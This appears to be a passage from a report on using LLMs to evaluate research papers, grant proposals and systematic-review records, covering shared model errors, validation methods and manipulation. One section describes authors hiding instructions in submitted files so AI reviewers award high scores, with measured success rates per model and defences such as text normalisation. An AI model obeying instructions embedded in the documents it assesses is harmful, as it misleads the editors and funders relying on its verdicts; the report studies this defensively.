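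Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (*Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, 2026) argue that machine review may favour research that fits familiar patterns and penalise ideas that break with them. They expect researchers to respond by tailoring their writing to the algorithm. Their argument is plausible because LLMs learn from much of the same published literature, but they measure only how well software can detect AI-written reviews. Baumann and colleagues did find that papers become more alike when an AI rewrites them to raise their scores, though similar writing doesn't necessarily mean similar ideas.

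Human panels can be conservative too. In the "la Caixa" trial, experienced readers agreed to drop two unusual projects that later won funding. Nobody seems to have tested whether different AI evaluators reject the same unconventional proposals, or whether they do so more often than different human panels. The argument that unconventional work is at risk therefore relies mostly on the five-funder calculation and on general evidence that LLMs share errors.

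### The objection that human review is noisier

Defenders of AI review can point out that human judgement is also unreliable. Baumann and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS in which roughly half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other reviewers. But they argue that human errors are spread across many people and partly cancel out, while AI errors are the same everywhere.

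Which side is right depends on how many evaluators there are. Suppose an AI evaluator's error has half the variance of a person's, but the correlation between errors is 0.5 for any two AI evaluators and 0.1 for any two people. Suppose AI and human errors are uncorrelated. The table shows the variance of a panel's average error, relative to a variance of 1 for one person's error.

| Number of judges | People only | AI only | Half people, half AI |
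|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | – |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

With these invented but reasonable numbers, the objection is correct for a single judge. If a review team can afford only one tired person, an AI evaluator may well be better. With four judges, human and AI panels are about equal, and with ten, the human panel is clearly better. A mixed panel does best at both sizes. The ICLR data fit these results in one respect, because human and AI scores together predicted acceptance better (0.884) than either did alone, although the same doubts about acceptance apply.

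The table covers one paper at a time. If the same AI evaluator appraises thousands of papers, a single mistake can affect whole topics or methods, and averaging over papers won't remove it. But as in screening, a shared mistake is easier to correct once someone notices it.

### Mixing models and prompts

An institution can try to avoid shared errors by using several prompts or several models. Different prompts help very little. When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the answers or made the output more random, the nine LLMs were still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. When the LLMs reasoned step by step before answering, that number fell to 1.9.

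Using models from different companies helps more in some tests than in others. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used LLMs to check product data for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Its panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but was still more accurate than any single combination. In Kohli's test, the correlations within and between families differed much less, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies.

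Choosing models by measuring their errors is more promising. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 LLMs counted as only about two judges on the same kind of task as Kohli's. They took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with less accurate models that made different mistakes. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. To use this method, a funder would also need proposals with known correct answers, which funders rarely have.

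Majority voting can override a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together were right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A team that doesn't know which model is best may still prefer a panel, but it should look at the disagreements instead of just counting votes.

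People can settle disagreements between models, though it takes a lot of work. Kohli's nine models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items. If people had judged all 681 correctly, they would have removed about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. The other 29 were on items where all nine models agreed, so nobody would have checked them.

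## How submitters can influence an AI evaluator

If many institutions use similar AI evaluators, a submitter who learns what one evaluator overrates can use that knowledge with the others too. Nearly all the evidence on influencing AI evaluators comes from peer review, where some authors have already tried to influence AI reviewers.

### From better research to hidden instructions

Suppose an AI-generated review criticizes a paper for testing its method on only two datasets. The author can improve the research by testing the method on a third. The author can also explain more clearly why two are enough, which improves the presentation and may help human readers too. Another option is to tailor the paper to a known evaluator by rewording the text and getting new reviews from the same AI model until the criticism disappears. The author can also hide an instruction to the AI reviewer in the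 file.

Current rules clearly forbid only hidden instructions. ICML's 2026 call for papers allowed authors to use LLMs for writing and research, but Baumann and colleagues note that ICML threatened to reject any paper containing a hidden instruction. ICLR classes hidden instructions as research misconduct, according to Li and colleagues. An author who hides an instruction is concealing something from the people responsible for the decision, unlike one who rewords the visible text.

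Rewording becomes misconduct when the new text claims more than the evidence supports. An author who uses AI can do this without noticing. When Baumann and colleagues had LLMs rewrite papers, some edits added interpretations that had no basis in the experiments.

### Why an LLM can obey the text it is assessing

An LLM receives the reviewer's request and the contents of the paper as a single stream of text, with no firm barrier between them. Developers train models to follow instructions from the user rather than the document, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

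Submitters can hide text that human readers won't see but that software may extract from the file and pass to the model. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026), a study of office documents, points out that the model then has no basis for telling hidden text from visible text. Hidden false claims can mislead the model, as can hidden instructions, and human readers can't question them because they don't see them.

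### The 2025 discovery

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions, including Waseda University, KAIST, Peking University and Columbia University, according to the report as quoted in Schneier (2025), *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. Most of the papers were in computer science. The journal *Nature* separately found 18 such papers, according to TechSpot's *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review*.

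Some authors withdrew their papers, while others, according to an article by FirstPrinciples, defended the instructions as a precaution against inattentive reviewers who rely on LLMs. One author called the instructions a legitimate test of whether reviewers were following the rules. The defence has some merit, because the instructions have no effect if the reviewer reads the paper personally.

ICML rejected this argument. Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, quotes its reply that an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. The claim to be testing reviewers is also weak because an author who only wanted to expose AI use could have asked for a harmless marker, as ICML's organisers later did. These authors asked for praise instead. Where a conference permits LLMs or runs its own AI reviewer, the instruction doesn't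 target anyone who is breaking the rules.

Publishers and research bodies have also begun to act. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted that new South Korean guidelines ban hidden prompts. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis retracted a published study in November 2026 for breaching its editorial policies. The five authors had confirmed inserting the instructions, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). The instructions were still in the article when the journal published it.

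### How well hidden instructions work

In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Choi, Jun and colleagues tested how a hidden instruction in a paper affects reviews by LLMs. They made three more versions of one urology paper, with flaws in the methods, the results or the discussion. Three small LLMs reviewed each version 30 times under each condition. With a hidden instruction, the average score out of 5 rose from 2.50 to 5.00 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 3.14 to 4.85 for GPT-4o mini and from 4.00 to 4.99 for Claude 3 Haiku. The share of reviews recommending acceptance rose from 0% to nearly 100%.

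The models also found fewer flaws. They identified every planted flaw in 18.9% of reviews without the instruction and 8.5% with it. Telling the models to be strict didn't help much. Two of them still recommended acceptance every time, and GPT-4o mini recommended minor revisions for every manuscript. The experiment used versions of a single paper, so the 30 repetitions show that the effect is consistent but not how it varies between papers.

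Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 or earlier on 180 medical manuscripts in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*. They hid instructions in the manuscripts telling each model to give the opposite of its first recommendation. The models changed their recommendations in 84.4% of cases, and in 76.8% when the prompt warned them about such instructions. With the same warning, DeepSeek-V3 detected the instruction in 61% of manuscripts but changed its recommendation in 99%.

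The models had accepted most manuscripts at first, so 643 of the 720 instructions behind these totals asked for rejection, which no author would do. The other 77 asked for acceptance and worked 58 times without the warning (75%) and 31 times with it (40%). A warning may therefore be more useful against authors than the totals suggest, though 77 cases is a small sample. Each model read each version only once, so some recommendations might have changed even without the instruction.

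Some newer models are much harder to influence. Li and colleagues tested a hidden instruction on papers that each model had scored below 8 out of 10. GPT-5.4 raised the scores of 9.5% of these papers, and only 1.8% reached 8 or more. Claude Haiku 4.5 was similarly resistant. Gemini 3 Flash raised the scores of about three quarters of its papers, and about two thirds reached 8 or more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was about as easy to influence as Gemini 3 Flash, even though it was released after GPT-5.4, so newer models are not always more resistant. There seem to be no published tests of this kind on the strongest models of late 2026.

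### Rewriting without new results

Even a perfect filter for hidden text can't stop authors from changing the visible text. Baumann and colleagues gave an LLM the source of a paper and an AI review of it, and had the LLM rewrite the paper once, with no new experiments. They did this for 60 ICLR 2026 papers under 24 conditions, which combined four prompts, two rewriting models and three AI reviewers. The average score rose by 0.45 points out of 10, and the rewriting cost about 25 cents per paper.

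One of the four prompts, used in a quarter of the 24 conditions, told the rewriting model to try to subvert the AI reviewer. But scores rose in nearly all the conditions, including most of those that used the other three prompts. The rewritten papers were also more alike. The average similarity between two papers' abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

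A gain of 0.45 would be hard to notice in a single review, because GPT-5.5's scores for the same paper typically vary by about half a point from one review to the next (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Style over Substance?*). But rewriting mostly pushes scores up, so averaging several AI reviews would not remove the gain.

Authors can gain more by revising repeatedly. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had software revise papers over several rounds in response to AI reviews, without changing any results. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points, and three quarters of the papers gained at least one point. One paper rose from 3 to 6 with the same two datasets, which the AI reviewer first criticised as too few and later praised. Some of the average gain may be luck, because the software kept whichever version scored highest. Papers with real gaps in their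 experiments levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5, so the evidence still limited the score.

Yang and colleagues also tested software that revised papers in response to AI reviews without trying to game the reviewer. The revisions raised scores by 0.90 points with one model and 0.55 with another, more than half the gain from deliberate gaming on the same papers. An honest author who keeps revising until the AI reviewer gives a good review may therefore get much of the same advantage, and a rule against gaming would have to distinguish honest revision from gaming by the author's intention.

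### Confident and cautious wording

In October 2026, Macharla Vasu and colleagues isolated the effect of style by having Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR papers, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. Six LLMs then reviewed both versions. For the remaining papers in the table, both versions got the same score.

| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average score, confident | Average score, cautious |
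|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 | 5.3 |

All six models gave the confident versions of the papers higher scores on average than the cautious versions, though the difference was tiny for GPT-5.5. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

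The models seem to penalize caution more than they reward confidence. All six scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The cautious versions were also extreme, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals, and a reviewer could reasonably read so much hedging as a weaker claim. Sounding bolder would probably do little to raise an ordinary paper's score, but being unusually open about uncertainty may lower a paper's score.

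The same study compared wording typical of native and non-native writers of English. None of the six models showed a significant preference in the main test.

### Why a fixed evaluator invites tailoring

Tailoring a paper to an AI evaluator pays if four things are true:

- The evaluator is fixed, so whatever raises a score in a trial will also raise it after submission.
- Authors can query the evaluator, or one like it, cheaply and as often as they want.
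- The score responds to something that is easier to change than the research.
- The score affects who gets published or funded.

When wording affects an AI evaluator's score, authors have a reason to keep revising it until further changes no longer raise the score. Authors who refuse to do this are at a disadvantage. If everyone does it, nobody gains an advantage, but the scores become less informative about the research.

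A conference that runs one AI system on every paper, as AAAI did, is using a fixed evaluator. An author doesn't need the same model to raise a paper's rating. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded only the abstracts of papers, without knowing which model would review them. Ratings rose by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini. The process took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper.

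Submitters can raise their scores much more by querying the evaluator repeatedly. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, a single rewrite raised scores by about 0.3 points, while repeated revision of the same papers raised them by 1.0 to 1.5. An author can't do this with human reviewers, who take months to answer and are usually different people the next time.

The weakest part of the argument at present is the claim that influencing an AI evaluator changes decisions. The AAAI system gave no scores, and people still decide which papers most conferences accept. The argument applies more directly to reviewers who secretly let an LLM choose the score, and to triage tools like CRANE's that reject proposals before anyone reads them.

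### A model of authors and reviewers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, use game theory to study how authors and reviewers adapt to each other. Authors choose between research designed to be accepted and exploratory research. Reviewers choose between careful review and superficial review, which relies on easily checked signs of merit. Humans and AI systems can do either kind of review. In the main example, an author gains 1 from an accepted paper and loses 0.1 by doing acceptance-oriented work or 0.2 by doing exploratory work.

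| | Under careful review | Under superficial review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented: chance of acceptance | 45% | 65% |
| Acceptance-oriented: payoff after costs | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Exploratory: chance of acceptance | 65% | 45% |
| Exploratory: payoff after costs | 0.45 | 0.25 |

In Liu and colleagues' model, people gradually copy whichever choice has the higher payoff. If a share *y* of reviews is superficial, acceptance-oriented work has a payoff of 0.35 + 0.2*y* and exploratory work has a payoff of 0.45 − 0.2*y*. The two are equal when *y* is 25%, so authors start to switch to acceptance-oriented work while three quarters of reviews are still careful. Liu and colleagues also assume that acceptance-oriented work adds to reviewers' workload, and that superficial review becomes the better choice for reviewers once more than half of authors produce such work.

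The research community then settles into one of two stable states. Either exploratory research and careful review reinforce each other, or acceptance-oriented research and superficial review do. Journals accept 65% of papers in both states, so publication counts can't be used to tell them apart. If an acceptance-oriented paper has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the second state produces 40% less value. If it has 20% more value than an exploratory one, the second state produces more. The relative value of the two kinds of paper is an assumption of the model, so the model doesn't prove that the second state harms science.

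To escape the bad state in this example when every volunteer reviewer is superficial, the institution has to arrange careful reviews for more than 75% of papers, so that exploratory work has the higher payoff. Rewarding careful reviewers also works, and the institution can eventually withdraw the rewards if enough people have changed their habits. But if acceptance-oriented authors can write twice as many papers, their payoff is 0.70, compared with 0.45 for exploratory work, even when every review is careful. AI tools that make papers easier to write could have this effect even without AI reviewers.

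All these numbers are invented for illustration, and Liu and colleagues say they are describing a mechanism, not forecasting what any conference will do. The rewriting experiments support the assumption that some reviewers reward changes that don't improve the research, but they don't show that superficial review disadvantages exploratory work. On that point, Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals. People in the study were more likely to select proposals that humans had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not.

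### Human reviewers and clearer writing

Human reviewers are also swayed by style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary experimental evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native. The LLMs in their own test showed little preference for native-seeming English, so AI reviewers may be fairer to some authors than people are. Authors can also manipulate human review, for example by secretly agreeing to favour each other's papers.

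A trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next, and an author can't test it on all of them. A rewrite that gets a better review from one AI system, however, often gets better reviews from others. If a conference replaced human reviewers, whose biases vary, with a single AI system, authors could exploit that system's bias much more easily, even if it were smaller than the average person's.

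Clearer writing saves readers time, and AI can give researchers who struggle with English the kind of help that others get from colleagues. Part of the 0.45 points may be a fair reward for this clarity. Clarity is unlikely to explain all of it, because Yang and colleagues found that changing how a paper presented its contribution worked better than polishing its sentences. The best test would be for experts to review both versions without knowing which was which, but neither rewriting study reports such a test among its main results.

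A good AI reviewer might also be worth having even if authors can manipulate it a little. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they tried, which is a serious argument for using AI reviews. But a reviewer's performance on ordinary papers doesn't show how it will perform once authors have adapted their papers to it, and King and Worthington list manipulation among the known concerns.

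### Safeguards

Hidden instructions are the easiest problem to reduce. Text normalisation converts a submission to a standard form before the AI evaluator reads it, ideally one containing only what a person would see on the page. *ChatGPT* (2025) describes a tool that reads an image of each page and compares that reading with the text in the file. The method can be expensive for large numbers of papers and depends on how accurately the software reads the images. Normalisation is still a better defence than a warning in the prompt, because it removes the instruction instead of asking the model to ignore it.

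Penalties also work well against hidden instructions, because the evidence is in the file. Organisers still need to check that the author added the text, since some conferences now insert hidden markers of their own. Penalties are nearly useless against rewriting, because conferences allow authors to use AI for editing, and Gal notes that a reworded abstract is hard to distinguish from an ordinarily edited one.

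An institution can keep its evaluator secret or change it often, so that authors can't test their papers against it as precisely before submitting. However, Gal's results show that authors can gain without knowing the model, and Yang and colleagues found that revisions made for one model also worked on another. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator for bias, which is why Baumann and colleagues want organisers to publish their models and prompts. A reasonable compromise is to publish these after the decisions and use a different system in the next round. Organisers who offer authors AI feedback before submission, as ICML did, should avoid using the same system to score the papers later.

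Checking papers against their data and code is more promising, because rewriting the text doesn't change what the code did. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of AI-generated research in which the auditor detected methodological faults with 53.7% accuracy with the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the records of how the work was done. The researchers built the test cases themselves, so the gain may be different for ordinary papers. Authors can also falsify records, but that takes more work than rewording an abstract and is plainly fraud. The check works best for computational research. A grant proposal usually has no results to check, so a funder that relies on AI scores is especially exposed to persuasive wording.

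## How to validate an AI evaluator

Validating an AI evaluator means showing that its errors are rare enough, and do little enough harm, for the decision that depends on it. This is hard because few judgements about research are as easy to check as whether a paper's code produces the reported result, which running the code can settle. Most tests compare the evaluator's output with a reference standard, so their results are only as trustworthy as that standard.

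### What counts as correct

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) sorts ten common criteria from 13 sets of reviewer guidelines by whether reliable evidence exists when reviewers have to decide.

| Can reviewers check it at decision time? | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Mostly | Completeness of reporting |
| Partly | Technical soundness, adequacy of methods, coverage of earlier work, reproducibility, ethics |
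| No | Novelty, significance, fit with the journal or conference, clarity |

If an AI evaluator reports that a trial doesn't state how many patients dropped out, anyone can check this by reading the paper. Soundness is harder to check. Finding a mistake in a proof settles the question, but a reviewer who finds none may have missed one. Significance depends on what other researchers later do with the work.

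Parts of this classification are debatable. A single earlier paper with the same result disproves a claim to novelty, and a conference could measure clarity by asking readers what they had understood. But the order is a useful guide for designing a test. Testers can write a reliable answer key for completeness and a partial one, made up of known errors, for soundness. They can only judge significance by collecting opinions or waiting to see whether the work proves important.

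Even answer keys for checkable facts contain mistakes. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items people extract for systematic reviews contain errors, most of them minor. If testers used such data as the answer key and counted every mismatch as an error, an evaluator that extracted everything perfectly would appear about 85% accurate and would score lower than one that repeated the reviewers' mistakes.

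Testers can improve the answer key by having experts re-examine every item on which the key and the evaluator differ, without telling the experts which answer came from which source. This misses errors that the key and the evaluator share, so the experts should also check a random sample of the items on which the answers match.

### Two committees for the same paper

When no answer key exists, testers usually measure how often an AI evaluator agrees with people. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers measured how often people agree with each other by sending about 10% of submissions to two committees, each with its own reviewers and area chair. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, re-examined it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported the 2021 experiment.

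| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers with opposite decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Opposite decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

The committees agreed only modestly more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of about 0.31 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021. Some of the disagreements were close. The 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if a borderline acceptance paired with a rejection counts as agreement, as does a borderline rejection paired with an acceptance as an ordinary poster. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

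Other conferences seem to have similar levels of disagreement. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used the public scores of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 to simulate a second committee, and estimated that 20% to 25% of decisions would change. The true figure may be a little higher, because when the method was tested against the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9% disagreement and the real committees had disagreed on 26.6%.

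An AI evaluator that agrees with NeurIPS decisions 77% of the time is not necessarily as good as a human committee, even though the second committee agreed with the first at that rate in 2021. Each committee accepted only about 23% of papers, so a program that rejected every paper would also have agreed about 77% of the time.

Kappa would expose that program, but it can't show whether the human decisions were right. Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

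score = quality that all reviewers perceive + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper

Weak agreement with individual reviewers doesn't prove that an AI evaluator is bad, because a reviewer's score partly reflects personal opinion that other reviewers don't share. The variance of the scores was 1.28 for the part that reviewers shared, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for personal opinion. Once the organisers had corrected for leniency, personal opinion made up about half of the remaining variance. Even an evaluator that measured the shared part perfectly would have a correlation of only √(1.28 / 2.55), or 0.71, with a single reviewer's corrected score. At ICLR 2026, where the correlation between two human reviewers' scores was 0.18, the same reasoning gives a maximum of about 0.42.

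Strong agreement with other reviewers doesn't prove that an AI evaluator is good. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers for having long reference lists would be consistent but wrong. Cortes and Lawrence also say that if errors are unavoidable, varied errors may be better than consistent ones.

"Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review: Revisiting the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment" compared reviewers' scores with citations seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers that could be traced. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are a crude measure of value, and accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which lowers any correlation. Still, the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at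 ranking strong ones. Agreement with reviewers is therefore a more defensible standard for a tool that flags the weakest submissions than for one that picks the best.

### How many relevant records a test needs

Even with a perfect answer key, a test may include too few relevant items to show much. If an evaluator's true sensitivity is *s*, and its misses are independent, the chance that it finds all *n* relevant records in a test is *sⁿ*. In the 500-record screening test described earlier, two models found all 8 relevant records. An evaluator with a true sensitivity of 63% would do that 2.5% of the time, since 0.63⁸ ≈ 0.025. By the usual standard for a 95% confidence interval, a result of 8 out of 8 rules out only sensitivities below 63%. (The study gave a lower limit of 68% because it used a different approximation.)

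By the same standard, an evaluator has to find 72 relevant records without missing any to show that its sensitivity is at least 95%. If it misses one, the test needs 110 relevant records. In a search where 1% of the records are relevant, people would have to screen about 7,200 records to find 72, which is most of the work the evaluator was meant to save. Many reviews include fewer than 50 studies, which is too few for this test.

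Testers can combine several reviews to reach 72 relevant studies, but the average may hide a failure in one of them. If an evaluator finds all 10 relevant studies in each of nine reviews but only 5 of 10 in a tenth, its overall sensitivity is 95%, even though the tenth review has lost half of its evidence. Running the evaluator again on the same records can't replace testing it on more studies, because repeat runs only measure how consistent its answers are.

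A review team can instead look for misses among the records the evaluator rejected. In the example of 10,000 records, the evaluator kept 95 relevant records and rejected 8,915 records. Suppose the team reads a random sample of 300 rejected records and finds none relevant. If 1% of the rejected records were relevant, a sample of that size would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The team therefore can't confidently rule out that the evaluator missed about 89 relevant records. In that case, it found 95 of 184 relevant records, a sensitivity of about 52%.

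This is a pessimistic limit, not the most likely value. (It allows a 5% chance of error in one direction, slightly looser than the 2.5% used above.) But it shows that a clean sample of 300 provides little reassurance. After a clean sample of 1,000, the limit is about 25 missed studies, or a sensitivity of 79%. To raise the sensitivity limit to 95%, the team would have to read about 3,500 rejected records and find nothing relevant. An evaluator that had missed 5 studies, for a sensitivity of exactly 95%, would produce such a clean sample only about one time in twelve.

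The team can also check whether the evaluator kept studies that experts already know. This takes very little effort and can expose a badly written prompt. But well-known studies are probably easier to recognise than obscure ones, so passing this check is weak evidence that the evaluator kept the others it should have.

### Leakage and locked test sets

Leakage occurs when the test answers have influenced the model or its prompt, which inflates the measured performance. It probably happens most often during prompt tuning, when a team tries a prompt, looks at the mistakes, rewrites the prompt and tests it again on the same records. The final score then partly reflects how well the prompt fits those particular records.

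A team that tests several prompts on the same records and keeps the best one can get an impressive result by luck alone. A prompt with a true sensitivity of 80% has a 17% chance of finding all of 8 relevant records. If a team tries ten such prompts, and their misses are unrelated, there is an 84% chance that at least one finds all 8. Real prompts tend to miss the same records, so the true chance is lower, but a prompt chosen for its high score is still likely to do worse on new records.

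The remedy is to lock the test set. The team divides the records at random, tunes the prompt on one part, and fixes the model and the prompt before running them on the other part. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, published in June 2026, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues looked for this and other safeguards in 229 studies that had tested LLMs on 440 review tasks. They found that for 439 of the tasks (99.8%), the original researchers did not report locking the test set before they tuned the prompt.

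Some researchers may have locked the test set without mentioning it, and some may not have tuned their prompts at all, so readers can't tell which results are affected. The studies also poorly reported other details needed to repeat them, averaging 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 for describing the model and 0.12 for providing information about a protocol. For 47.5% of the tasks, the researchers nevertheless claimed that the LLM was ready for practical use, though nearly always with qualifications.

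Leakage can also come from the model's training data. Published systematic reviews list the studies they included, so a model trained on them may reproduce those lists instead of applying the inclusion criteria. Locking the test set doesn't prevent this. Testers can use reviews that came out after the model's training data ended, or unpublished ones. If the evaluator can search the web, testers also need to keep it from finding the review during the test.

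A model update can change the results in either direction. The new version may apply a criterion differently, so the sensitivity measured on the old version no longer holds. It may also have been trained on newer publications. A review from 2025 could be a fair test for a model whose training data ended in 2024, but not for a successor that may have been trained on that review. Users may not know about an update, because companies can change a model hosted on their own servers without changing its name.

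An institution can keep a private test set and run it again whenever the model or prompt changes. It should add new items from time to time, because staff who keep choosing whichever version scores best on the same items end up tuning the evaluator to the test set.

### What each kind of test can show

Testers have several designs to choose from, and each one answers a different question.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
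|---|---|---|
| Retrospective benchmark | Agreement with past decisions | Whether those decisions were right |
| Planted errors | The share of known errors that the evaluator finds | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
| Rewriting without new content | Whether wording changes the verdict | Whether the verdict is right |
| Random audit of exclusions | Misses in real use | Rare misses, unless the sample is very large |
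| Randomised trial | How the evaluator changes people's decisions | Whether the new decisions are better |
| Later outcomes | Whether the favoured work turned out well | What the rejected work would have achieved |

A retrospective benchmark is a sensible first test because it is inexpensive and harms nobody. If an evaluator does badly on past cases, a more expensive test may not be worthwhile. Good results still need to be confirmed in real use, where records are messier and relevant ones are rarer. Leakage can also inflate benchmark results, and it is hard to rule out for old decisions.

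Testers can plant errors in papers and count how many the evaluator finds, which gives a measure that doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions. They also need clean copies of the same papers, because an evaluator that called every paragraph faulty would find every planted error. An LLM may spot errors written by a similar LLM unusually easily, so it is safer to have people write at least some of them. To test screening, a review team can mix eligible studies from an earlier review into the results of a new search and count how many the evaluator keeps.

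An evaluator's verdict should stay the same when a paper is reworded but its content is unchanged. Testers need to know how much the score varies when the same evaluator scores the same text twice, because only a larger change can be attributed to the wording. They also need to confirm that the content is unchanged. Baumann and colleagues counted words and found that rewritten papers used more hedging terms, such as "may", and more emphatic ones, such as "robust". Word counts can't establish that the claims stayed the same, so an expert has to compare the two versions.

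These two tests work best together because a good evaluator should change its verdict when the research changes, but not when only the wording does. An evaluator that gives every paper a 5 would pass the rewording test but fail the test in which testers plant a serious error.

An audit of exclusions is the only test in the table that directly counts the work an evaluator wrongly rejects while in use. Given the sample sizes above, it is a poor way to prove high sensitivity in a single review, but it is better at detecting large failures. If an evaluator has wrongly rejected 200 studies out of 8,915, a sample of 300 will almost certainly include at least one of them. A conference or funder that audits every round can also pool the results over several years, as long as the evaluator stays the same.

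Randomised trials are the best way to learn how an evaluator affects the people who use it. Organisers need to be clear about what they are randomising. The ICML 2026 experiment, for example, measured the effect of permission to use an LLM, not of using one. A conference could also repeat the NeurIPS design, sending some papers to two human committees and others to one human committee and one AI-assisted committee. Without the first group, organisers couldn't tell whether a 25% disagreement between the AI-assisted and human committees was unusual. They would need about 1,200 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in disagreement from 23% to 28%.

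Later outcomes come closest to measuring merit, but they arrive slowly and, because of the missing-outcome problem, are mostly available for work that someone chose to support. Cortes and Lawrence waited seven years for their citation counts. If a funder waited that long, the model it was testing would no longer be in use. Testing a current model on proposals from seven years ago is quicker, but its training data may reveal which projects succeeded. Acceptance and funding also attract attention and resources, so a favourable decision can itself improve the outcome used to evaluate it.

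### Rules for evidence reviews

Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 253 people who work on systematic reviews, health technology assessments and guidelines. Of these, 89% had used an automation tool, but they often stopped using the tools. The biggest barrier was not knowing enough about how well a tool performed.

The October 2025 joint position statement by Flemyng and colleagues makes validation the responsibility of review authors. It covers Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, four organisations that publish systematic reviews. Review authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review, and they remain responsible for the result. Under the statement, developers should also publish clear information about their tools.

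The principle is reasonable, because people who choose a tool should have to justify it. But the key messages of the statement set no figure for sensitivity, and the calculations above show that a single team can rarely demonstrate 95% sensitivity with its own records. In practice, authors will have to rely on other people's tests, so the quality of those tests matters a great deal.

The statement supports RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations for people who develop, choose or use AI tools for reviews. Cochrane reports that version 4 came out in March 2026. It sorts uses of AI into five categories, which Cochrane reproduces in its announcement of the tools for its platform study:

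| Category | What reviewers may do with the output |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use it directly, while accounting for known limitations |
| Human verification required | Use it after a person has checked it, typically by reading all of it |
| Requires validation within the review | Use it if a test in that same review shows adequate performance |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Treat it as a starting point or an addition to the established method |
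| Not acceptable for use | Don't rely on it |

The category depends on the task and the type of tool. RAISE rates AI agents as acceptable for early exploration of the literature but warns against using them for the formal search. Asking a general LLM to suggest review questions requires human verification, because the suggestions may be biased or repeat earlier reviews.

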